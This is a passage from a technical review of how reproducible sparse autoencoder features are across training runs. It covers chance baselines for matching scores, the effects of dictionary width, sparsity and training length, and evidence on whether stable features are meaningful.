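To compare activations, a researcher runs both SAEs on the same held-out text and correlates the features' activations token by token. This takes more computation than comparing weights, and measuring rare features requires a lot of text. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations. Peng and colleagues found lower persistence for activations than for directions in both embedding models, which also suggests that the choice of measure can affect the conclusion.

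### What chance alone would give

An MMCS of 0.3 sounds like some agreement, but two random dictionaries can reach it. For a random direction in d dimensions, the cosine with any fixed direction is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size. When d is large, its distribution is close to a bell curve, so the chance that it exceeds some value t is at most about exp(−dt²/2). With m random directions to choose from, the expected number above t is then at most

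m · exp(−dt²/2)

This equals 1 when

t = √(2 ln(m) / d)

The best of the m cosines should therefore be close to this value:

| Dimensions | Width | Best cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,024 | 0.33 |
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.13 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 |
| 768 | 131,072 | 0.18 |

The formula gives values about a tenth too high at these sizes because it starts from an upper bound. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives the baseline for MMCS more exactly, from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines. Its predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. One-to-one matching needs its own, slightly lower baseline because features can't share a partner. Patil and colleagues compute this baseline by matching two random dictionaries of the same size as the real ones.

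Without this correction, wider dictionaries can look more stable than they are. Suppose that half of the features return exactly at every width and the rest have only chance matches. In 768 dimensions, MMCS would rise from 0.57 at 1,024 features to 0.59 at 131,072, although the same share of features returned. In 128 dimensions it would rise from about 0.66 to about 0.71. A simple remedy is

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

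which gives 0.5 in all four cases. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance in the same way.

Liu instead divides the MMCS by its random baseline. In a small 128-dimensional network that learned arithmetic modulo 113, the MMCS of TopK SAEs eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. On a layer of the language model Pythia-410M, SAEs of different widths all ended between 4.3 and 4.7 times random. These ratios are hard to compare across models because a perfect score of 1 is 3.3 times random when the baseline is 0.30, but more than 6 times random when it is 0.16.

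The share of features with a match above a cosine of 0.7 needs no correction for chance, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close. This is an advantage of threshold measures when comparing dictionaries of different widths, although the threshold is arbitrary.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares every stability score with a random baseline for that measure. In low-compute experiments, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised agreement between directions, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction, corrected decoder matching and activation agreement together, along with a test against known features or a practical task.

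Comparisons that share a run are dependent. Five runs make ten pairs, and each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run affects 40% of the scores. Error bars calculated as if the ten pairs were independent will be too narrow.

Matching better than random directions is only weak evidence that features are stable. One reason is that the features may not spread evenly over all dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions. Using 60% of the 768 dimensions in the formula raises the baseline for 16,384 features from 0.16 to about 0.21, a modest increase.

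Training can also create agreement that has little to do with what the SAE has learned. In one of Liu's experiments, restarting inactive features raised MMCS to 0.888 at the tenth pass through the data, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Measuring at the tenth pass would have given a misleading score, even though it was far above chance.

Cluster analysts use a stricter baseline: they run the whole procedure on data without clusters. The equivalent here would be to train SAEs with different seeds on artificial activations that have the same overall spread as the real ones but no sparse features, then measure how well those SAEs agree. Patil and colleagues show why trained baselines matter, although for a different score, which compares SAE features with physical quantities such as the curvature of a temperature profile. For the heat equation, SAE features from untrained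 networks matched these quantities as well as features from the network that had learned to solve it, which a comparison with random directions would not have shown.

### Choosing the number of patterns in gene images

Biologists have already used dictionary stability to choose a dictionary's size. Wu, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression*, studied images of fruit-fly embryos that show where each gene is active. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the images as

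X ≈ DA

Each column of X is one image, each column of D is one of K patterns, and A holds the strength of each pattern in each image. No entry of D or A can be negative. As in an SAE, one image can combine several patterns, so the method can't rely on assigning each image to a single group.

For each K, the method factorises altered versions of the data many times and measures how much the resulting dictionaries differ. Cahill, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions*, give the formulas in their study of the mouse brain. If C holds the correlations between the patterns in D and D′, one version of the dissimilarity is

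dsim(D, D′) = (1/2K) · (2K − Σₗ maxₖ Cₖₗ − Σₖ maxₗ Cₖₗ)

With cosines in place of correlations, this is 1 minus the average of the two MMCS scores. For A and B it gives 1 − (0.80 + 0.92)/2 = 0.14. The alternative version uses Hungarian matching and gives 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The instability of K is the average over all pairs of N runs:

γ(K) = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ dsim(Dₚ, D_q), summed over p < q

The analyst chooses the K with the lowest instability. From the runs at that K, the code for the fruit-fly study then keeps the dictionary with the best fit, measured by the lowest value of the factorisation's objective.

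Wu and colleagues obtained 21 patterns. Biologists had destroyed cells with a laser to map which parts of the embryo develop into which tissues, and the patterns resembled that map. Networks built from the patterns also reproduced 10 of the 11 links in a well-studied group of interacting genes. These checks support the patterns, but they don't show that 20 or 22 patterns would have been worse.

Cahill and colleagues factorised three-dimensional images of 4,345 genes in the mouse brain, with 100 runs for each number of patterns, K, from 8 to 30. Instability was lowest at K = 11, at 0.020, compared with 0.04 at 12, 0.03 at 13 and 0.14 at 30. Both dissimilarity formulas led to the same choice. Fit alone would have favoured the largest dictionary, since the average correlation between original and reconstructed images rose from 0.62 at 11 patterns to 0.69 at 30. Most of the 11 patterns corresponded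 to known brain regions or combinations of them, but one seemed to capture noise, so a pattern can be stable without being biologically meaningful.

This is encouraging for SAEs because the patterns overlapped heavily, with 58% of genes using at least nine of the 11. But the computation was much smaller than SAE training. One factorisation took 26 seconds on a laptop, so all 2,300 runs would take about 17 hours. That makes it practical to test every K from 8 to 30. An SAE researcher who tests only a few doublings of dictionary size could miss a narrow minimum in instability. The patterns were also far fewer than the data's dimensions, whereas SAE dictionaries are usually wider than the activation vector.

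### What to change between runs

A stability score also depends on how the runs differ:

| What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Seed | Whether different starting weights lead to the same dictionary |
| Order of the data | Whether the dictionary depends on when examples come up in training |
| Sample from the same corpus | Whether the features depend on the particular texts drawn |
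| Corpus | Whether the features carry over to other kinds of text |

Classical methods mostly resample the data or add noise to it, while most work on SAE stability changes only the seed. For the mouse-brain images, Cahill and colleagues found an instability of around 10⁻² near the best K when they resampled the data, but 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ when they changed only the random starting point. Every run on the same data reached practically the same solution, so changing only the starting point would not have helped them choose K.

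SAEs are far more sensitive to the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the features in one SAE with 131,000 entries were shared between seeds. Changing the seed is therefore a demanding test of SAE training, but it can't reveal which features every run learns from a peculiarity of the same data. If the seed also controls how the data are shuffled, the comparison mixes the effects of starting weights and data order.

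Resampling affects rare features most. A feature that is active on one token in ten million would be missing from about 61% of samples of 5 million tokens, but a sample of 500 million would contain about 50 examples. This may partly explain why Ghosh and colleagues found so few strict matches between SAEs trained on small samples and their 500-million-token reference. Their comparison changes both the amount of data and which data are selected, so it measures the effect of having less data together with ordinary sampling variation. Comparing SAEs trained on two separate samples of equal size would isolate the sampling variation.

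When SAEs are trained on different corpora, a feature that appears in only one SAE isn't necessarily unreliable. An SAE trained without legal texts, for example, is unlikely to learn a feature for case citations. The share of features that Peng and colleagues matched across collections (26–59%) therefore partly reflects real differences between the texts.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will learn the same features as one trained on all of it under four conditions. Both SAEs must minimise the same loss, have enough data to estimate it accurately, and come close to the best solution. That solution must also be identifiable. The differences between the dictionaries then shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. If two dictionaries disagree in practice, any of these conditions could have failed, and the stability score alone doesn't show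 which.

The theorem implies that, as with ideal k-means, every width with a unique best dictionary would be stable given unlimited data and perfect training. Instability can help choose a width only because real training is imperfect and uses limited data, or because some widths have several equally good dictionaries.

Changing the seed and the data separately, then together, would help identify why dictionaries differ. If they differ as much on the same data as on fresh samples, the problem is mainly in training or the lack of a unique solution. If they differ only on fresh samples, more data should help. The runs on fresh samples need both shared and different seeds, because identical starting weights could make two dictionaries agree for reasons unrelated to the data.

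## Does seed stability fall as the dictionary grows?

The best-known evidence that wider dictionaries are less stable comes from Paulo and Belrose. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. By their strict matching test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

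These two results come from different models, so width may not explain the gap. But Paulo and Belrose also varied one setting at a time on Pythia-160M. The shared fraction fell when they added features to the dictionary and when they raised k, and it rose with longer training. They conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

In later measurements, however, whether stability falls with width depends on the score used, on k, and on how long the wider dictionaries are trained.

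### Shares and numbers of stable features

Gerasimov and colleagues compared three widths of TopK SAE on three layers of three language models. The table uses their 95% and 5% cut-offs for stable and unstable features. Its last column is the number of stable features, calculated as the stable share times the width.

| Model and layer | Stable, 16K | Stable, 32K | Stable, 64K | Unstable, 16K → 64K | Number stable, 16K → 64K |
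|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 21.9% → 8.8% | 5,600 → 25,400 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 8.0% → 5.1% | 7,300 → 28,300 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% | 3.1% → 4.0% | 7,900 → 28,400 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 13.6% → 4.9% | 6,900 → 41,500 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% | 6.2% → 46.8% | 8,400 → 20,700 |
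| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% | 6.4% → 11.4% | 7,600 → 29,900 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% | 4.2% → 2.1% | 10,700 → 38,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 1.3% → 2.4% | 9,200 → 31,600 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% | 0.5% → 2.0% | 11,200 → 33,400 |

The stable share falls at both steps in five of the nine layers and rises at both steps in two. In layers 7 and 10 of Pythia, it rises and then falls. But the number of stable features goes up in every layer. In layer 12 of Gemma, it more than triples, from about 9,200 to 31,600, while the stable share drops from 56.3% to 48.2%. The wider dictionary is therefore more useful to someone who wants a long list of stable features, though a single feature picked from it at random is less likely to be stable.

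In layer 7 of both GPT-2 and Gemma, the stable and unstable shares both fall as the dictionary grows, because a larger share of its features reappears in some runs but not in others. Widening the dictionary therefore appears to make it less reliable if only the stable share is reported, and more reliable if only the unstable share is reported.

Neither the share nor the number of stable features is a good rule for choosing a width. Doubling the width reduces the number only if the share falls by more than half, so choosing by the number nearly always leads to the widest dictionary, as choosing by reconstruction error does. Choosing by the share is likely to lead to a narrower dictionary, because the share falls when a wider dictionary keeps all the common features and adds rarer, less stable ones.

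The number of stable features gained from the additional entries is more informative. In layer 12 of Gemma, the first doubling adds 16,384 entries and about 8,700 stable features, a rate of 53%. The second adds 32,768 entries and about 13,600 stable features, a rate of 42%. The rate falls slowly, and these figures don't identify a width at which to stop.

In layer 7 of Pythia, by contrast, the rate falls from just over 60% for the first doubling to only 6% for the second, which adds about 2,100 stable features and 27,500 unstable ones. One possible cause is inactive features. Training rarely updates them, so they keep nearly random directions that have practically no chance of a match in another run, and they all count as unstable. Repeating the comparison with active features only would test this explanation.

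The number of stable features can also rise without a gain in information. If a weekday feature splits into seven features, one for each day, and every seed finds all seven, the count rises by six.

The share and the number also move in opposite directions for text embeddings. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini dictionaries with a new seed and matched the features one to one:

| Width | k | Features with a match | Share |
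|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

When the dictionary grew eightfold, from 512 to 4,096 features, with k unchanged, the share fell by only 5 points. It fell by more than 32 points over the next eightfold increase, but k also doubled, so this drop cannot be attributed to width alone.

The 54.5% at a width of 32,768 is not much higher than the 48% of features that persisted in both wider dictionaries. Much of the apparent effect of widening the dictionary may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

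### The effects of k and SAE type

In a separate comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues trained several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with a width of 16,384. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set activations below it to zero. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct its input at several values of k at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

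| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

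The stable share for TopK with k = 64 is 52.2% in this table, but the width table lists 44.7% for the same layer and width, so the figures are comparable only within each table.

At an L0 of about 60, the share of stable features is 29 percentage points higher in the ReLU SAE than in the TopK SAE, a larger difference than any change in the width table. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. They note that earlier reports of more than 90% shared features in GPT-2 came from ReLU SAEs narrower than theirs. Comparing a narrow ReLU dictionary with a wide TopK one would greatly overstate the effect of width.

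The more stable SAE types usually reconstruct less accurately at the same L0, but this doesn't fully explain their stability. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explains almost as much variance as a TopK SAE with k = 32, but 76.4% of its features are stable, compared with 61.9% for the TopK SAE. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as a TopK SAE with k = 80, and its share of stable features is 10 percentage points higher. In both cases the more stable SAE uses more features per input.

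Raising k from 32 to 80 in the TopK SAEs improves the reconstruction and lowers the stable share by 12 points. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on active features reduces how much solutions can vary between seeds. Raising k from 32 to 64 lowers the stable share by about 10 points. If k has a similar effect in the Gemini dictionaries, it accounts for only part of their 32-point drop.

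The effect can be much larger at high k. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each k. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256.

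Inactive features explain some of this collapse, since 69% of the features in the k = 256 dictionary never fired. Among those that did fire, about 16% were stable, still far below the share in the other two settings. The model's activations have only 512 dimensions, and an SAE with k = 256 can use half that many features on every input. Many different sets of directions can then reconstruct the activations well, and little constrains two runs to learn the same set.

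Paulo and Belrose argue that feature absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence, because when fewer features are active (lower k), absorption gets worse but seeds agree more.

This is also a reason not to use stability to choose k. A rule that maximised the share of stable features would favour a very small k, which encourages blended features, and two runs with different seeds might well learn the same blends.

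### Training length

Experimenters often train dictionaries of every width on the same amount of text. In the standard setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, with k = 64 and 1 billion tokens, a dictionary with 16,384 features gets an average of 3.9 million activations per feature, while one with 65,536 gets slightly under 1 million. The wider dictionary could therefore look less stable only because each feature has had less training.

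Stability does depend heavily on the amount of training. Lim and colleagues measured this for their SAEs with k = 64, counting only the features that matched in both of the other runs or in neither. The share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion.

A dictionary can keep changing after its reconstruction error levels off. For SAEs trained on Liu's modular arithmetic network, reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Someone who stopped training after 20 passes would have measured stability too early.

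Liu also shows how this can create a false effect of width. The experiment used SAEs on layer 21 of Pythia-410M, with widths from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. At first, a threshold in this ratio seemed to separate stable dictionaries from unstable ones. With enough training the threshold disappeared, and stability at every width ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value.

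This is the best evidence that undertraining can explain a decline in stability with width, but it has two limits. First, the activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the widest dictionary can't have had more than 10,240 features, fewer than the narrowest in the width table above. Second, although every width became equally stable, the final stability was not very high. The random value for a dictionary of this size is about 0.12, so the average best cosine was probably no more than about 0.6, and many features must still have lacked a close match.

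Longer training doesn't remove all instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 for between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly. The experiment used only one width, so it doesn't show whether the plateau is higher for wider dictionaries.

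Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons with a 500-million-token reference show the same lag. The table gives the share of Gemma-2-2B features with a strict match in the reference. BatchTopK limits the average number of active features across a batch rather than the number on each input.

| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

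For both types, the share was still rising when training stopped. ReLU SAEs were again ahead, particularly with little data.

These shares do not measure seed stability, and they may be higher than different seeds would produce. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features from a small-data SAE and the reference, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 in one case and 1,507 in the other). With thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same weights. If they did, most BatchTopK features ended up in different directions even without a change of seed.

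It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from more training steps. The paper describes the number of steps as fixed, but also reports that each activation was used once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million activations give about 2,400 steps and 500 million give about 244,000.

Most of these experiments also used the same data order for every seed. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes dictionaries easier to match, so runs that differ in both starting weights and data order may agree less than the runs reported above.

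### Widths and sparsity levels together

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied both width and L0. They trained six types of SAE on two language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They trained each type with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features and an L0 of about 32, 64 and 128, using three seeds for every combination. They compared these SAEs with a new method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL).

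ConSDL has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the activations that best reconstruct the input with the current dictionary, subject to an L1 penalty. It then recalculates the strengths of the selected features without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage that L1 causes, and uses the new strengths to update the feature directions. Another penalty applies when features that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

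Across all settings, matched ConSDL features had an average cosine of 0.84 between seeds, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.78. The six SAE types averaged about 0.71 and 0.57. ConSDL beat the best SAE type on each measure, by only 2% on cosine but by 13% on correlation.

For ConSDL, the number of features with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 between seeds grew with width. For most SAE types, it grew more slowly or levelled off, particularly on the image models. In CLIP, with 12,288 features and an L0 of 128, about 9,000 ConSDL features passed this threshold, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. The number of stable features kept rising with width in the language models that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, but it doesn't always do so. Where it levels off, almost all the extra dictionary entries are features that don't recur across seeds.

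Artificial data help to show why wide SAEs do badly. Choi and colleagues generated activations with 768 dimensions from known true features, about 60 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly as many entries as there were true features. The table gives the average cosine between true and learned features when all true features are equally common:

| True features and SAE width | ReLU | TopK |
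|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

At 12,288 features, the TopK score is close to the score expected for random directions. Agreement between seeds tended to fall along with recovery of the true features, and both also declined when some true features were much rarer than others.

All the SAEs trained on a million examples, so each true feature appeared about 19,500 times in the smallest problem and 4,900 times in the largest. We would expect some decline in stability with fewer examples of each feature, but ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly at every size from the same number of examples. The data therefore contained enough information to identify all 12,288 features, and the SAEs failed because of how they learned.

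Choi and colleagues blame the encoder, which has to estimate all the activations in one step. Its errors affect how training updates the feature directions. To test this, they kept the trained dictionaries fixed and searched for better activations for each input. In the smallest problem, the correlation between the ReLU SAE's activations and the true ones rose from 0.83 to 0.98. In the largest, the TopK SAE's correlation stayed at 0.02 because the directions were already wrong after training, so better activations have to be available during training to be of much use.

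If real models behave the same way, the loss of stability in wide dictionaries is partly a weakness of the standard training method and not a sign that the dictionary has more entries than the model has features. On real models' activations, however, ConSDL's average cosine between seeds was 0.84, so much of the disagreement remained. ConSDL also takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues did not try it on dictionaries with more than 12,288 features or on models with billions of parameters.

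Duplicate features can also inflate stability scores. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL's average cosine between seeds on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates of others. Storing a reproducible direction many times raises both the share and the number of stable features without adding new directions, so a comparison of widths needs to count duplicates.

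ConSDL's larger number of stable features comes partly from splitting, where several features describe the same thing in finer detail. One golden retriever feature in a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 features corresponded to six in the dictionary with 12,288, including features for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. L0 also rose from 32 to 128 between these two dictionaries. The ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever feature at both widths, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98.

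### Predicting stability from a single run

All these measurements require several training runs at each width. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run to try to predict which features would reappear. Most are simple, such as how often a feature is active. The least obvious is crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

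They trained a logistic regression classifier on SAEs with k = 64 to separate features that matched in both of the other runs (stable) from features that matched in neither (unstable). They evaluated it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Statistic | AUROC |
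|---|---|
| Crowding | 0.816 |
| Rise in reconstruction error without the feature | 0.802 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Size of encoder weights | 0.614 |
| How often the feature is active | 0.610 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

The task was easier than it would be in practice, because it excluded features that matched in only one of the other runs. It also excluded features that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. Even so, the classifier did much better than using frequency alone.

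Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable across runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while each might divide a crowded region differently. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every run represents with several features.

A crowded feature has more neighbours in the other dictionary that it could match by accident, but the matches seem to be real. Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any real correspondence with the first dictionary. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than chance. They also compared activations on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched features, and at most 0.03 between a feature and its second-best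 match.

A classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models. It scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, about 0.01 less than classifiers trained on those models' own features. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772 with the statistics rescaled for that model, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2 small itself. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because removing a feature changes the reconstruction error by very different amounts in the two models.

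Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone. It worked about as well on a dictionary from another seed as on the original, but it can't transfer to a model with a different number of dimensions because it takes the whole direction as input. They also gave GPT-5 short descriptions of 50 stable and 50 unstable features, labelled by group without revealing what the groups were. GPT-5 then sorted 100 new descriptions with 88% accuracy, which is possible because unstable features more often respond to spelling and other surface details.

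These methods still need several runs at the start to supply the labelled examples. They are mainly useful for picking out the more trustworthy features of an existing dictionary, such as a public SAE with only one available seed.

These classifiers are less suitable for choosing a width. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks the features of one dictionary, but comparing widths requires an estimate of how many features are stable at each width. Lim and colleagues weighted stable and unstable features equally in training, so the classifier's output doesn't reflect how common each kind is. Its performance also depends on how long the SAE has trained. A classifier trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens had an AUROC of only 0.697 on the same SAEs at 1 billion tokens.

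Crowding may change with width. Peng and colleagues found features for words starting with "a" and for their two-letter beginnings. The median cosine among these features was 0.144 in a dictionary with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072, which also had a higher k. They attribute the higher cosine to blends that share part of the "a" direction. If that is common, some crowded features are blends that every seed reproduces, and crowding could fall in a wider dictionary without a loss of stability. Lim and colleagues changed the width only when they changed the model, so their results don't show whether a classifier trained at one width would work at another.

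## Are stable features the right ones?

Choosing a width by stability makes sense only if the features that reappear when training is repeated are the ones a researcher wants. Reappearance shows that training finds a feature reliably, but not that the language model uses it. A feature that fails to reappear may still describe something real.

### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features in their 96 GPT-2 runs by setting some of each to zero. They removed N randomly chosen stable features in one test and 4N unstable ones in another, to make up for the unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. Removing the stable features also affected GPT-2's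 next-token predictions much more when the edited reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

The reconstruction result is partly expected, because SAEs are trained to reduce squared error and every run is therefore likely to learn the features that reduce it most. The prediction result is better evidence because SAE training doesn't use predictions, although worse reconstruction usually hurts them too. Comparing stable and unstable features that reduce the error equally would separate the effect on predictions from the effect on reconstruction.

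Stable features also persist across layers more often. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs on each layer of GPT-2, stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer's dictionary.

Stable features also have better explanations. On SAEBench's automated interpretability test, the share of features with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as high among stable features as among unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words starting with "Tor", while a typical stable feature responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

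Song and colleagues found that closely matched features usually have similar explanations. They paired the features of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. In the same SAEs, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

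### A control with random weights

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable. Many explanations of the features still scored well. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe even if the network has never learned what the word means.

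Stability therefore detects a failure that explanation scores miss. The control shows that SAEs don't learn equally stable features from every network of this shape. But it can't show that a particular stable feature is a unit of the trained model, because a blend of two learned concepts would also be missing from the random copy.

### Agreement and recovery when the truth is known

With artificial data, researchers can check whether runs that agree more also recover the true features better. Song and colleagues did this for TopK SAEs in three situations. Both scores in the table are average cosines after one-to-one matching, ignoring sign.

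| Dictionary | True features | Width | Match with true features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | Close to 0.97 |
| Too wide | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too narrow | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

At the right size, the two scores rose together during training and ended close to each other. The dictionary that was too wide contained nearly all the true features, but its surplus entries differed between runs. All 800 features were equally common, so nothing favoured one selection of 80 over another in the narrow dictionary.

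Agreement was highest at the right size, as a stability rule for choosing width would require. But the three rows come from different artificial problems. A proper test would hold the true features fixed and vary only the width. Also, a low score alone doesn't show whether a dictionary is too wide or too narrow.

Most of the narrow dictionary's apparent recovery could be chance. In a version with 20-dimensional activations, its scores were 0.74 and 0.62, but among 800 random directions in 20 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.67. The right-sized problem had only eight dimensions, where one-to-one matching of random directions gives about 0.6. The TopK score of 0.97 is far above this baseline, but a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63, barely above it.

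A narrow dictionary recovers common features better than rare ones. Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten groups of unequal frequency. A group twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many dictionary entries, and the SAE recovered its features better. This fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues and suggests that the most frequent stable features are the safest to trust.

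Song and colleagues conclude that agreement is a useful proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown, but they warn that consistent features can still misrepresent the model.

### Unstable features can be real

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in an average run had no match in any of the other eight under their strict test. Features found in more runs had explanations that scored better on average, but some features found only once also had high-scoring explanations. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words.

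Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their high scores, so the examples show that these features exist but not how common they are. The control with random weights also shows that a good explanation is weak evidence that a feature is true. Still, the examples show that a single run can miss patterns that a researcher would want to know about.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a real pattern might fail to reappear as a single feature because different runs may describe the same region of activation space with different directions. To test this, they found the directions that best summarise the unstable features of one GPT-2 run. These directions captured almost as much of another run's unstable features as they did of the original run's.

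This is good evidence that unstable features aren't random noise, but they spread over a large shared region, the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable.

An artificial example shows how the ambiguity can arise. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly with every seed. The features they learned for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly.

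This is because two directions are enough to reach any point in a plane. Suppose a true feature points at 45 degrees. An SAE with an entry at 45 degrees can represent it exactly, but so can an SAE with entries at 0 and 90 degrees, or at 30 and 60 degrees, by activating both. Squared error therefore doesn't distinguish between these sets. Sparsity does little to distinguish them either, because an average input contains only 1.6 of the 20 features, and an input that contains three of them needs only two entries from a suitable set. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues does not cover this case, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

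Ambiguity within the plane can't fully explain the result, though. If each run had spread 20 entries around the plane, nearly all would have had a match within the 46 degrees the threshold allows. Many learned entries must have pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together in it.

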